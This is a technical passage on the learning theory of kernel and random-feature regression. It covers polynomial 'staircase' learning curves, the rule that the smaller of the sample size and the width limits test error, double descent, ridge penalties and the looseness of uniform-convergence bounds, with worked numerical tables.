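A statistician who knew that the target was a sum of cubic functions of single coordinates could regress on x_i, x_i² and x_i³ for each i. A few hundred noise-free examples would determine that model's roughly 300 coefficients. The kernel method needs hundreds of times more data because it gives the same weight to all 171,600 cubic components, including products such as x_5x_17x_80.

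For the plain ReLU kernel, which has no cubic part, no amount of data is enough.

### Deep networks in the linearised regime

The lower bound also covers some networks with many layers. When a network is very wide and its weights barely change during training, its output is approximately linear in those changes. Training then amounts to kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel. The value of this kernel for two inputs is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to all the weights at those inputs.

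Suppose the network is fully connected and its initial weights are independent Gaussians whose variance depends only on the layer. The input affects the output only through its inner products with the first-layer weight vectors. Rotating the input has the same effect on these products as rotating the weight vectors the other way, and rotating the weight vectors does not change their distribution. The infinite-width neural tangent kernel is therefore rotation-invariant at any depth.

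Adding layers changes the numbers κ_k, which changes the built-in penalty and how quickly the error falls once n reaches d^k, but it cannot move the steps to a lower power of d. In this regime, a network with fifty layers still needs on the order of d³ examples to learn x_1³ − 3x_1.

This bound does not apply to convolutional networks, because they treat neighbouring coordinates differently from distant ones, so their kernels are not rotation-invariant. Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Learning Curves and Higher-Order Scaling Limits for Dot Product Kernel Regression*, work out the count for a network with one convolutional layer and non-overlapping patches. With six patches of 20 coordinates each, the kernel has 6 × 1,520 = 9,120 cubic components, compared with 295,120 for a rotation-invariant kernel on the same 120 coordinates. But this convolutional kernel can only represent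 sums of functions that each depend on one patch.

### What happens at the steps

The theorems of Ghorbani and colleagues leave out the steps themselves, where n is a constant multiple of d^ℓ. There the degree-ℓ part of the kernel matrix is neither close to the identity nor simple enough to treat as an ordinary polynomial regression. Misiakiewicz, Xiao and colleagues, and Hu and Lu (2022), in *Sharp Asymptotics of Kernel Ridge Regression Beyond the Linear Regime*, calculated the test error in this case. Writing f_ℓ for the degree-ℓ part of the target, the limit is

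‖f_ℓ‖² b + (‖f_>ℓ‖² + τ²) v + ‖f_>ℓ‖².

The factors b and v depend only on the ratio n/B_ℓ and the relative penalty ζ = (κ_>ℓ + λ)/κ_ℓ. As n/B_ℓ increases, b falls from 1 to 0 while the model learns the degree-ℓ part. The factor v peaks near n = B_ℓ and is close to zero when n/B_ℓ is very small or very large. At n = B_ℓ, with r = √(1 + 4/ζ), the formula simplifies to b = 1/r and v = (r − 1)²/(4r).

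These are the formulas for ridge regression on B_ℓ independent Gaussian features. The degree-ℓ components are far from independent, since all are functions of the same d coordinates. But each depends, at least approximately, on only a few other components. Misiakiewicz used this to prove that the eigenvalues of the overlap matrix follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, which also describes matrices with independent entries.

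In the formula, v multiplies the unlearned part of the target as well as the noise. The model cannot yet distinguish a high-degree part from random errors in the labels, so the test error can rise near n = B_ℓ even when the labels are noise-free. The kernel has infinitely many components and can fit the labels exactly on both sides of this point. What changes there is whether the degree-ℓ components alone are numerous enough to fit n labels. (The peak at N = n in models of finite width has a similar origin.)

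Whether we see a peak depends on the built-in penalty. Hu and Lu plot the error for the kernel 1 + z + z²/2 + z³/30, where z is the cosine of the angle between two inputs, with λ = 0.0001. Their formula gives the following values at n = B_ℓ:

| Step ℓ | Relative penalty ζ | Noise factor v |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.067 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 8.6 |

At the first two steps, the kernel's higher-degree terms limit the noise. At the third step no such terms remain, and almost nothing limits it. The plotted error has no peak at the first step, a mild one at the second and a sharp one at the third.

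For the shifted ReLU kernel, the relative penalty at the quadratic step is about 0.22. When the target is the one that is 40 per cent linear, 40 per cent quadratic, and 10 per cent each cubic and quartic, the error without noise falls from 0.6 to 0.2 across this step and is about 0.42 at n = B_2. If the noise has the same variance as the target, the error at that point is about 1.1, which is worse than predicting a constant. Far enough on either side of the step, the same noise barely raises the error.

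The formulas also give a more precise answer for x_1³ − 3x_1, because Hu and Lu's theorem covers targets that depend on a single direction. With the shifted ReLU kernel, no noise and d = 100, the predicted error is still 0.53 when n equals B_3 = 171,600, and it falls to 0.1 at around 760,000 examples, not far from d³ = 1,000,000.

Xiao and colleagues tested their predictions at d = 24 with noise-free labels, no explicit penalty and up to 24,000 examples, enough to cover the first four steps. The predictions matched the simulated errors closely, including the peaks. In a related experiment with convolutional kernels, they varied the ratio of κ_k to κ_(k+1). The error had several peaks at ratios of 32 and 128 but fell steadily at ratios of 2 and 8.

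The proofs by Misiakiewicz and by Xiao and colleagues assume that the target's coefficients of degree ℓ and higher are random. Xiao and colleagues' simulations suggested this assumption was unnecessary, because individual targets followed the same curve. Misiakiewicz and Saeed's later theorem covers fixed targets.

The formulas for the steps assume inputs that vary equally in every direction. *Learning between the peaks* (Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro, 2026) instead uses Gaussian inputs whose variance along the j-th direction is proportional to j^(−α). For α between 0 and 1, a degree-m target that is strongly aligned with the high-variance directions can be learned from on the order of d^(m(1−α)) examples, instead of d^m. With α = 0.5, a cubic target of this kind takes about d^1.5 examples, or 1,000 at d = 100, ignoring constants. The peaks from noise stay at whole powers of d, though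 they become lower as α grows. The error for this cubic target can therefore drop at d^1.5 examples and peak at d².

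## When width and data are both limited, which one sets the test error?

A real model has a finite number of neurons N and is trained on a finite number of samples n. Ghorbani and colleagues worked out the two extremes, unlimited data and unlimited width, and conjectured that between them the smaller of n and N limits the test error. Mei and colleagues proved this in 2021.

The finite case is harder to analyze than either extreme. With infinitely many neurons, the kernel K is fixed and only the training inputs are random. With N neurons, the kernel K_N is also random, so a proof has to control the randomness of the neurons and the data together.

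### The smaller number decides

On the sphere or the hypercube, suppose that n lies between d^(s+δ) and d^(s+1−δ), and N between d^(t+δ) and d^(t+1−δ), for whole numbers s and t and some fixed δ > 0. Suppose also that the larger of n and N exceeds the smaller by a factor of at least d^δ. Let ℓ be the smaller of s and t. Then for any ε > 0, with probability approaching 1 as d grows, the test error of ridge regression on the random features lies within

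ε(‖f*‖² + ‖f_>ℓ‖²_(2+η) + τ²)

of ‖f_>ℓ‖², the mean square of the target's part above degree ℓ. As before, τ² is the noise variance. The middle term is like ‖f_>ℓ‖², except that it averages a power slightly higher than 2, so the unlearned part of the target must not be concentrated on very rare inputs.

The result holds for every penalty λ from zero up to order 1 when N > n, and up to order n/N when n > N. This assumes each feature is scaled by 1/√N. Because the range includes zero, the result covers the minimum-norm interpolator.

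Misiakiewicz and Montanari write the same result as

R(n, N) ≈ max{R(n, ∞), R(∞, N)},

where R(n, N) is the test error with n samples and N neurons. It may seem odd that the two errors do not add up, as they do in Rahimi and Recht's bound of order 1/√N + 1/√n. The reason is that a shortage of samples and a shortage of neurons cost the model the same components. Both remove the highest degrees first. If n = d^1.3 and N = d^2.6, too few samples rule out everything above degree 1, and too few neurons rule out everything above degree 2, which the model had already lost.

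Mei and colleagues state their general theorem in terms of the kernel's components, listed in order of decreasing weight, rather than polynomials. The smaller of n and N determines a cut-off in this list. The model learns the components before the cut-off almost perfectly and predicts zero for the rest. On the sphere and the hypercube, with a suitable activation function, the components are listed in order of polynomial degree.

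### What the kernel has to satisfy

One of the theorem's three main assumptions, hypercontractivity, limits how spiky the leading components can be. For any function g built from these components and any whole number k, the average of g^(2k) must be at most a constant times the k-th power of the average of g².

Hypercontractivity rules out functions such as one that equals 1,000 on one input in a million and zero elsewhere. The mean square of this function is 1, but its mean fourth power is a million. A training set of 10,000 examples has a 99 per cent chance of containing only inputs where the function is zero. Excluding such functions lets averages over the training set approximate true averages. The same condition applies to functions of the weight vectors, because the N neurons are also a random sample.

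Low-degree polynomials on the sphere and the hypercube satisfy this condition. In any dimension, the mean fourth power of a degree-ℓ polynomial is at most 9^ℓ times the square of its mean square. For the quadratic x_1² − 1 on a high-dimensional sphere, the ratio is about 15, well below the bound of 81.

The kernel's diagonal must also be nearly constant. Once the leading components are removed, the kernel must take almost the same value whenever a training input is paired with itself, and the corresponding condition must hold for the neurons. In the previous section, the high-degree part of the kernel matrix was close to κ_>ℓ times the identity, so it acted like a ridge penalty. If the diagonal entries varied, the model would fit some examples under a larger penalty than others. Mei and colleagues describe this assumption as a kind of symmetry, in which most inputs are roughly equivalent.

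On the sphere, the diagonal is exactly constant because a rotation can take any input to any other. Inputs of very different lengths would break the assumption. If half the inputs were twice as long as the rest, plain ReLU features would be twice as large on the long inputs, and the diagonal entries for those inputs would be four times as large.

Finally, the theorem assumes a spectral gap, which means that the sample size must fall between two well-separated groups of components. In the notation of the previous section, where ξ_k is the weight of each degree-k component, the condition on n when n is smaller than N is

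κ_>ℓ/ξ_ℓ ≪ n ≪ κ_>ℓ/ξ_(ℓ+1).

Ridge regression keeps a fraction of roughly nξ_k/(nξ_k + κ_>ℓ) of a degree-k component. The left inequality makes this fraction close to 1 at degree ℓ, and the right one makes it close to 0 at degree ℓ + 1. Since ξ_k is of order d^(−k), the condition means that n is well above d^ℓ and well below d^(ℓ+1). When N is smaller than n, the same condition applies to N.

We can calculate this for the ReLU with a shift of 0.5 and d = 50. The theorem also requires the smaller of n and N to be well above the number of components the model learns, so the table gives the stricter lower limit.

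| Degrees learned | Smaller of n and N must be well above | and well below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 1 | 51 | 1,500 |
| 0 to 2 | 1,325 | 57,000 |
| 0 to 3 | 35,000 | 820,000 |

These ranges are not wide, and the last two overlap slightly, so at d = 50 the flat parts of the staircase should be short and the steps rounded. Mei and colleagues expect that without a gap, the error would change mainly for targets with a lot of their mean square near the cut-off. For infinitely wide models, they prove a version of the theorem that needs no gap, but its formula is more complicated.

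Some technical conditions also apply. The weights in the tail of the list must not shrink too fast, because the built-in penalty comes from many weak components. The activation function must contain every degree that the model is supposed to learn, and it must not be a low-degree polynomial, because then it would have no high-degree part to supply the penalty.

The hypercube needs one more condition, because it has very few components of the highest degrees. There is only one of degree d, the product of all the coordinates. If even a small share of the activation function were at that degree, this component would get a large weight and move ahead in the list. Smooth activation functions whose derivatives do not grow too fast satisfy the condition, which mainly excludes functions that oscillate very rapidly.

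### Exchanging samples and neurons

The number of examples n and the number of neurons N play such similar roles because of a symmetry in the feature table Φ, whose entry for neuron i and example j is σ(w_i·x_j). On the sphere, the weight vectors and the inputs both point in uniformly random directions, and only the angle between them affects the entry. A table for 5,000 examples and 200 neurons therefore has the same distribution as the transpose of a table for 200 examples and 5,000 neurons. Because of this symmetry, Misiakiewicz and Montanari analyse the table only for N above n in their proof.

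They split it into a low-degree part and a high-degree part, Φ = Φ_≤ℓ + Φ_>ℓ. The low-degree part has a rank of order d^ℓ, much smaller than either n or N, and it is large in the directions that it does cover. The high-degree part looks like random noise. When N is well above n, its rows are nearly perpendicular and equally long, so

Φ_>ℓ Φ_>ℓᵀ / N ≈ κ_>ℓ I.

It is also almost uncorrelated with the low-degree part. Ridge regression on the random features then behaves like regression on polynomials of degree ℓ with a penalty of κ_>ℓ + λ. We found the same result at infinite width, so it also holds when N is large but finite.

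When n is well above N, the columns, rather than the rows, are nearly perpendicular. The high-degree parts of the neurons then add about κ_>ℓ(a_1² + … + a_N²) to the mean squared error. Least squares minimizes this term along with the rest of the error, so the term acts as a penalty on large weights. The model still reaches the approximation error by spreading a low-degree polynomial over many neurons, as it does with unlimited data.

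When n and N are close, Φ_>ℓ is nearly square, and a nearly square random matrix has some singular values close to zero. The penalty then almost vanishes in some directions, which causes the error peak at N = n. The proof avoids this by requiring n and N to differ by a factor of d^δ. Mei and colleagues say this specific requirement comes mainly from their method of proof. Some separation is still necessary, since earlier work by Mei and Montanari shows that keeping N/n fixed can give a worse error than infinite width. The difference disappears as the fixed ratio grows.

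The exchange argument applies only to the feature table, because examples have noisy labels and neurons have nothing comparable. The test error is therefore symmetric in the large-d limit but only approximately symmetric at finite d.

### Predictions and simulations in 50 dimensions

Mei and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a simulation on the sphere at d = 50. The target is the one from our earlier examples, with shares of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 at degrees 1 to 4. It depends on a single direction, and there is no noise. They fit minimum-norm weights to features from the ReLU with a shift of 0.5 over a grid of n and N, and average the test error over 10 repetitions.

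We can work out the theorem's predictions from the component counts before looking at the outcome. With n = 5,000, the samples are enough for the 50 linear and 1,274 quadratic components but not for the 22,050 cubic ones. If N = 200, the neurons are the tighter limit and are enough for only the linear components, so the predicted error is the quadratic, cubic and quartic share, 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6. If N = 100,000, the samples are the tighter limit, and the predicted error is the cubic and quartic share, 0.2. The predictions stay the same if n and N are exchanged, so a model with 5,000 neurons should also have an error of about 0.6 with 200 samples and about 0.2 with 100,000.

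These are predictions for large d, and d = 50 is only moderately large. A later result lets us estimate how far off they are. Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, prove that a closed-form expression approximates the test error at finite n and N. The only information it needs about the features is the eigenvalues of the feature map, which here means the weights ξ_k, and its predictions held up on real and synthetic data. For minimum-norm fits, it sets the cut-off ν by solving

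min(n, N) = Σ_k B_k ξ_k/(ξ_k + ν).

With no penalty, this is the equation for infinite width from the previous section, with the smaller of n and N in place of n. So the position of the cut-off depends only on the smaller number even at finite size. The larger number affects the error in other ways, which fade as it grows. For the shifted ReLU and this target, the expression gives approximately these values:

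| Samples n | Neurons N | Error in the large-d limit | Error at d = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 200 | 0.6 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 5,000 | 0.6 | 0.73 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 0.2 | 0.23 |

The simple count of components underestimates the test error by between 0.03 and 0.13, but it groups the four models correctly. When n and N are exchanged, the model with more samples than neurons has a slightly lower error in both pairs.

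In the simulation, the map of the test error looks symmetric in n and N, though small differences would be hard to see on it. The error peaks along the line N = n. It is still clearly above zero when n and N are both near d³ (125,000). This agrees with the theorem, since the target has a quartic part, and learning that part takes well over d⁴ samples and neurons, or more than six million of each. For any given n, the error is close to its best value once N reaches a power of n slightly above 1.

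I think the simulation is better evidence for the symmetry than for the staircase. At d = 50, the steps merge, as expected from the table of ranges. But the symmetry is easy to see on the map and would be hard to explain if width and data acted through separate mechanisms.

### With many more samples than weights, the gap closes

When n is far above N, the training and test errors both approach the approximation error. For the earlier model with 5,000 examples and 200 neurons, the best possible test error at d = 50 is about 0.63. If we treat the part of the target that the features cannot express as noise, least squares gives a training error of about 0.61 and a test error of about 0.66. The generalisation gap is therefore 0.05 with 25 examples per weight. With five million examples, both errors would be about 0.63 and the gap would be negligible.

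This supports the gap rule, although the extra data reduces the test error by only 0.03.

The gap rule gives a sufficient condition for a small gap, not a necessary one, so a model with many more weights than examples can also have a small gap. One example, at d = 50, is a noiseless target that is half linear and half quadratic, with no higher-degree parts. With 5,000 examples and 100,000 neurons, the model fits the training data exactly and its test error is about 0.005, so the gap is also about 0.005. With 5,000 examples and 200 neurons, the training error is about 0.52, the test error about 0.57, and the gap about 0.04. The model with 20 weights per example therefore has a much smaller gap than the one with 25 examples per weight.

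### With many more weights than samples, the error levels off

When the number of parameters N is far above the sample size n, the test error equals that of the infinitely wide model, up to a term that vanishes as d grows. Mei and colleagues point out that adding more parameters at that point makes the error neither worse nor better.

At finite d, the levelling off is gradual. The table below gives approximate values from the expression of Defilippis and colleagues for n = 5,000, d = 50 and the same four-part target. The last column shows how much noise adds to the test error, as a multiple of the noise variance τ², when the model fits every noisy label exactly.

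| Neurons N | Weights per example | Error without noise | Added by noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | 10 | 0.28 | 0.45 τ² |
| 100,000 | 20 | 0.26 | 0.39 τ² |
| 500,000 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.34 τ² |
| infinite | infinite | 0.25 | 0.33 τ² |

Both columns fall a little and then settle as we go down the table, whereas the overfitting warning implies that they should grow. Fitting the noise does some harm at this dimension, but adding weights reduces it. In the large-d limit, the noise adds nothing to the test error in any of these rows.

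A ratio of 2 is too small to reach this plateau. With N = 10,000 and n = 5,000, the same expression gives an error of about 0.47 without noise, because the peak at N = n still raises the error. A practitioner who saw only models of this size could easily conclude that the overfitting warning was right.

The warning fails here because it rests on the assumption that every extra weight adds freedom to fit the sample badly. Once N is well above n, extra neurons mainly bring the random kernel K_N closer to K. The minimum-norm solution spreads the fitted function over all the neurons, and the cut-off in the list of components stays the same.

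Computation is then the main reason to limit N. Mei and colleagues suggest choosing N close to n^(1+δ) for some small δ, since a wider model takes more computation to fit and evaluate without predicting noticeably better. An older analysis recommends only about √n neurons, but that figure is for a different problem, the error on the worst target in a restricted class.

The same theorem shows that the number of neurons, N, limits the test error when n is far larger than N. So widening the model would help mainly when N is below n. At n = 5,000 and d = 50, increasing N from 200 to 100,000 reduces the error from 0.66 to 0.26, and increasing it from 100,000 to infinity reduces the error by only about 0.01.

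### A second derivation, from statistical physics

In *Random features and polynomial rules* (2024), Aguirre-López, Franz and Pastore reach the same rule with a different method. Their inputs and first-layer weights have independent Gaussian entries, and their target is a random polynomial. They use the replica method, which physicists developed for disordered materials. It calculates the typical behaviour of a random system by averaging over many copies of the system that share the same randomness.

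A polynomial model plus noise can replace the random-feature model. If the width N is of order d^L, the parts of the neurons up to degree L become polynomial terms with adjustable coefficients, and everything above degree L becomes independent Gaussian noise. If the number of training samples n is of order d^K, the model learns as a polynomial of degree K when K is smaller than L, and of degree L when K is larger, so the smaller of n and N determines the degree.

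The derivation covers cases that the theorem leaves out, including n and N of the same order, and the replica formulas allow any convex loss function. But the derivation rests on assumptions that the physicists do not prove, such as that predictions on fresh inputs are Gaussian and that the parts of the features at different degrees occupy perpendicular spaces. They support these assumptions with partial arguments and numerical checks.

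Most of the experiments use d = 30 and a classification task, in which the label is the sign of the target polynomial and the error is the fraction of wrong answers. The activation function is the ELU, a relative of the ReLU that has a cubic part. With N = 10,000 and a target that is half linear and half quadratic, the error drops when n is around 30 and again when n is around 450, which is d²/2. It then peaks near n = N. Another experiment fixes n at 10,000 and varies N. The measured error follows the theory for a linear model when N is of order d, for a quadratic model when N is of order d², and for a cubic model when N is of order d³. It agrees closely with the theory over several orders of magnitude, though near the peak the agreement is sometimes only qualitative.

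Another experiment tested the requirement on the activation function. On a purely cubic target, a model with plain ReLU features stayed at chance level, with an error of one half, however many examples it received, while a model with ELU features learned the target.

Two independent derivations used different data distributions, so the rule probably doesn't depend on a special property of the sphere. The case where n and N are close needs more care. *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime* (2024) extends the exact formulas for ridge regression to n and N that are constant multiples of any powers of d, and finds the same two bottlenecks away from N = n. But *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) shows that when n and N are both of order d², replacing the features with a Gaussian model gives the wrong answer whenever the target has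 a linear part, as most targets do.

One result from Aguirre-López and colleagues limits the case against the overfitting warning. They trained models on the sign of a purely linear target, again at d = 30. The best models had more neurons than examples when there were 40 examples, but fewer when there were 200 or 400. At N = 10,000, adding data increased the error for a while as n approached 450.

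The theorem of Mei and colleagues allows this because sample sizes of 200 and 400 are too close to the number of quadratic components to count as well separated from d². About 36 per cent of the mean square of the sign of a linear function lies at degrees above one, and this part acts like noise in the labels. With a few hundred examples, a wide model begins to fit its quadratic components to this noise, because it has too little data to estimate their true coefficients, which are zero, accurately. A model with fewer neurons can barely represent quadratic functions, so it avoids most of this error. A smaller model can predict better than a much wider one when the target is simple and the sample size is near one of the steps.

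## Why is the test error worst when parameters and samples are equal in number?

In the simulation by Mei and colleagues, the test error peaked when the model had about as many neurons as training examples, a case their theorem does not cover. As the number of neurons N increases at a fixed sample size n, the error falls, climbs to a peak near N = n, and falls again. Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal named this curve double descent in 2019, although *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back about thirty years further, at least to work by Opper. Ordinary linear regression has the same peak, where simple geometry explains it.

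### Linear regression with Gaussian features

Suppose each of n examples has p features, all independent standard normal variables, and the label is a linear function of the features plus noise of variance σ². We fit the p coefficients by least squares, taking the minimum-norm solution when p exceeds n. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give the expected test error exactly for any n and p, extending a 1983 result by Breiman and Freedman for p up to n. On average, the noise adds

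σ² p/(n − p − 1) when p ≤ n − 2,

σ² n/(p − n − 1) when p ≥ n + 2.

When p is within one of n, the average is infinite. With n = 1,000 examples, the formulas give:

| Features p | Error added by noise |
| --- | --- |
| 500 | 1.0 σ² |
| 950 | 19 σ² |
| 990 | 110 σ² |
| 1,010 | 111 σ² |
| 1,050 | 20 σ² |
| 2,000 | 1.0 σ² |
| 10,000 | 0.1 σ² |

Each feature is a column of n numbers. When p is below n, least squares estimates a feature's coefficient only from the part of its column that is not a linear combination of the other p − 1 columns. The whole column has a squared length of about 1,000. At p = 500, the other columns leave 501 dimensions free, so the squared length of this part is about 501. At p = 990, its squared length is only about 11. The variance of the coefficient is σ² divided by this squared length, and the average of the squared length's reciprocal is 1/(n − p − 1). Adding the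 variances of all p coefficients gives the first formula.

Above the threshold, the same argument applies to the rows. The model must now match every label exactly. To change its prediction for one example without changing the others, it can use only the part of that example's row that is perpendicular to all the other rows. With 1,010 features, this part is again short, so matching a noisy label takes large coefficients. With 10,000 features, the rows are nearly perpendicular to each other, so small coefficients are enough.

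### Small singular values

The singular values of the feature matrix are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks directions in coefficient space. Along a direction with singular value s, the coefficients must change by 1/s to change the training predictions by one unit. Noise of variance σ² therefore increases the expected squared length of the coefficient vector by σ² times the sum of 1/s² over the nonzero singular values, and one very small s can dominate the sum.

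With 1,000 examples, a typical singular value of the feature matrix is about 32 when p is below n. The smallest is about 9 at p = 500, falls to about 0.2 at p = 990, and rises back to about 13 by p = 2,000. Near p = n, the fitted model has large coefficients whose effects nearly cancel on the training inputs but not on new ones, so the test error is large even though the training error is close to zero.

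The peak does not require Gaussian features. *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression* (2020) proves a lower bound on the error of unpenalised regression that does not depend on the features' distribution. But the peak does depend on the rank of the feature matrix, which can be lower than its number of columns. *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory* (2025) gives an example with linear echo state networks, which are recurrent networks with fixed internal weights and a trained output layer. These networks forget older inputs so quickly that many features are numerically close to zero. Their test error has no peak where the nominal number of features equals the number of samples, while random projections of the same size do have one.

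Belkin and colleagues' formula also covers features that affect the label but are missing from the model. Their effect on the label acts as extra noise, and the same factors multiply it. In one of their examples, 100 features matter equally on average, there are 40 training examples, and the noise variance is 4 per cent of the signal. If we add features in random order, the formula gives an error of 1 with no features, about 26 with 38 features, and 0.63 with all 100, which is the lowest error for any number of features.

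In a second example, the squared coefficients fall as 1/j² and a statistician adds the most important features first. The best model has 14 features and an error of about 0.08, while using all 100 gives an error of 0.63. So the error doesn't always fall lower in the second descent than in the first. In these examples, it does when the useful features are too weak or too hard to identify to pick out in advance.

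### The exact curve for random features

Random neurons are features of this kind, since no one has chosen them to suit the target. Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, derived their test error when N and n are both fixed multiples of the input dimension d, and d grows. In this range the model can learn only the linear part of the target. The limiting error is

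F₁² B + (F⋆² + τ²) V + F⋆²,

where F₁² is the mean square of the target's linear part, F⋆² that of its nonlinear part, and τ² the noise variance. The bias factor B and the variance factor V depend on N/d, n/d, the ridge penalty, and the ratio of the linear to the nonlinear mean square of the activation function. For the plain ReLU, this ratio is 0.25/0.091, or about 2.75.

The nonlinear part of the target enters V in the same way as noise. Mei and Montanari checked this with the ReLU at d = 100 and n = 300, using a linear target with noise and two noise-free targets whose quadratic part was the same size as that noise. The measured errors for all three followed the same theoretical curve.

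The full expressions for B and V are long, but they simplify when the penalty goes to zero. Write A(N) for the approximation error of a model with N neurons. The test error is then

A(N) + (A(N) + τ²) N/(n − N) when N < n,

E + (A(n) + τ²) n/(N − n) when N > n,

where E is the error of a very wide model on the same data. The factors are those of Gaussian linear regression, without the −1 that no longer matters at large sizes. They multiply the noise together with whatever part of the target the neurons cannot express.

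The table gives values for the ReLU, a linear target with mean square 1, d = 100 and n = 300. The third column is V, which multiplies the noise variance.

| Neurons N | Error without noise | Noise factor V |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| 150 | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| 270 | 1.6 | 9.0 |
| 330 | 1.5 | 10.3 |
| 600 | 0.17 | 1.3 |
| 3,000 | 0.044 | 0.43 |
| very wide | 0.028 | 0.32 |

At N = 300, both columns are infinite in the limit. The peak therefore appears even with perfect labels, which Mei and Montanari stress because many machine-learning tasks have almost no label noise. In linear regression with every relevant feature included, only the variance diverges. Here the bias diverges too, because 300 random neurons leave about 14 per cent of a linear function in 100 dimensions unexpressed, and the factor n/(N − n) magnifies this remainder. (Their "bias" is the error left after averaging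 over the label noise alone, so it includes the accidents of one particular draw of inputs and neurons.)

Above the threshold, both factors provably decrease strictly as N grows. Without noise, the best model below the threshold has about 150 neurons and an error of 0.62, more than twenty times the error of a very wide model.

Adding data can increase the error near the peak. With 600 neurons, the noise-free error rises from 0.17 to about 0.68 as the number of examples n grows from 300 to 540. With 6,000 examples, it falls to 0.07.

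The theorem has a technical gap because it lets d grow with a fixed positive penalty and only then shrinks the penalty to zero. Mei and Montanari conjecture that the minimum-norm interpolator has the same limit, and their simulations with a penalty of 10⁻⁸ agree closely with the formula in several dimensions.

### Removing the peak with a penalty

Ridge regression reduces the noise amplified by small singular values. A penalty λ replaces 1/s² in the noise term with s²/(s² + λ)², which goes to zero as s shrinks. Directions that the data barely determine then contribute almost no noise, though the penalty adds some bias.

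Mei and Montanari found that the peak shrinks as the penalty grows. If we choose the best penalty separately at each width, the peak disappears and the test error falls steadily with N. For the noise-free example above, their formula gives test errors of about 0.45 at N = 150, 0.26 at N = 300 and 0.14 at N = 600 with the best penalties.

For very wide models, an explicit penalty can make the error worse. The kernel has a built-in penalty, and whether it is large enough depends on the signal-to-noise ratio F₁²/(F⋆² + τ²). Mei and Montanari give a critical value for this ratio, which simplifies to the mean square of the activation function's linear part divided by that of its nonlinear part. With the ReLU, adding a penalty reduces the error when the signal-to-noise ratio is below 2.75 and increases it when the ratio is above.

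### The cost of a fixed ratio

The formula for N > n also gives a model's extra error compared with a very wide model. This is A(n) + τ² at N = 2n, a ninth of that at N = 10n, and a ninety-ninth at N = 100n. If the labels are noisy or the target has a nonlinear part, collecting more data while holding N/n at 2 does not remove the extra error, because A(n) + τ² does not go to zero in this regime.

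In *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*, Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz show that these results extend beyond models of linear size. When N and n are both constant multiples of d^ℓ, for a whole number ℓ, the error has the same form as in Mei and Montanari's theorem, with the number of degree-ℓ components in place of d and the degree-ℓ part of the target in place of the linear part. The peak at N = n appears for every power of d, whole or not, for the same reason as in the linear case.

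Suppose the earlier four-part target, which is 40 per cent linear, has no noise, and the number of neurons N and the number of examples n both grow like d^1.5. A very wide model learns the linear part and has an error of 0.6. The limiting error is 0.67 with N = 10n and 1.2 with N = 2n, which is worse than always predicting the mean. The N = 2n model has also learned the linear part, but the unlearned 60 per cent acts like noise in its labels.

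They tested the formulas at d = 100 with 12,500 examples, a mostly quadratic target and a small fixed penalty. Averaged over 100 trials, the measured error followed the predicted double descent and was lowest at large N/n. But they note that the best model can have far fewer neurons than examples if the penalty is too small and noise greatly increases the wide model's error.

### How far uniform-convergence bounds overshoot

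The overfitting warning has a mathematical basis in uniform convergence, the classical way to bound the generalisation gap. This method bounds the largest gap between test and training error over a class of functions, rather than the gap for the one function that training selects. The bounds typically have the form √(complexity/n). A small bound guarantees a small gap, but the selected function may still generalise well when the bound is large.

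Yang, Bai and Mei (2021), in *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, calculate how loose these bounds are. They measure complexity by the length of the output-weight vector instead of the number of weights, which is more favourable to the classical theory. Their class contains every weight vector whose squared length is at most a constant, such as 1.5, times that of the minimum-norm interpolator. They compare three quantities: the largest gap between test and training error over this class, the largest test error among functions in the class that fit the training data exactly, and the test error of the minimum-norm interpolator.

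For a linear target, a very wide model and n a large multiple of d, these quantities change with n as follows. The middle column leaves out the unavoidable noise in fresh labels where that applies.

| Quantity | With label noise | Without noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classical bound | grows as n^(1/2) | falls as n^(−1/2) |
| Worst interpolator in the class | stays constant | falls as 1/n |
| Minimum-norm interpolator | falls as 1/n | falls as 1/n² |

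With noisy labels, a hundred times more data makes the classical bound ten times larger, even though the true error becomes a hundred times smaller. The bound grows because fitting n noisy labels requires a weight vector whose squared length is proportional to n, so the function class expands faster than the extra data can constrain it. Without noise, the bound goes to zero, but far more slowly than the true error.

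Restricting the class to interpolators helps, but when the labels are noisy, the worst interpolator's error still does not vanish. Good prediction therefore depends on selecting the shortest interpolator, or one very close to it, and a bound that covers the whole class cannot reflect that choice. As N grows, the bounds do approach their wide limits at the rate 1/N, as the true error does.

The exponents come from fitting straight lines to numerical values of exact formulas, so they have no sampling error. The formulas rest on two assumptions about random matrices that Yang and colleagues believe but do not prove.

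### Counting effective parameters

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) instead keeps the classical U-shaped curve and changes what is counted on its horizontal axis. A minimum-norm fit with N > n uses only n directions in feature space. It gives the same predictions as finding the n principal components of the feature table, without using the labels, and then fitting one coefficient for each component. Features beyond n improve the components but add no fitted coefficients.

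An experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, separated the effect of fitting more components from the effect of adding excess features. It used 10,000 training images and random cosine features. When the number of fitted components increased and the number of excess features stayed fixed, the test error fell and then rose. When features were added and the number of components stayed fixed, the error only fell. Switching between the two kinds of increase at different points moved the peak, removed it or produced several. But this changes the fitting method, since regression on fewer components than the number of samples, n, is itself a form of regularisation. For the minimum-norm fit, the peak stays where the number of parameters, N, equals n.

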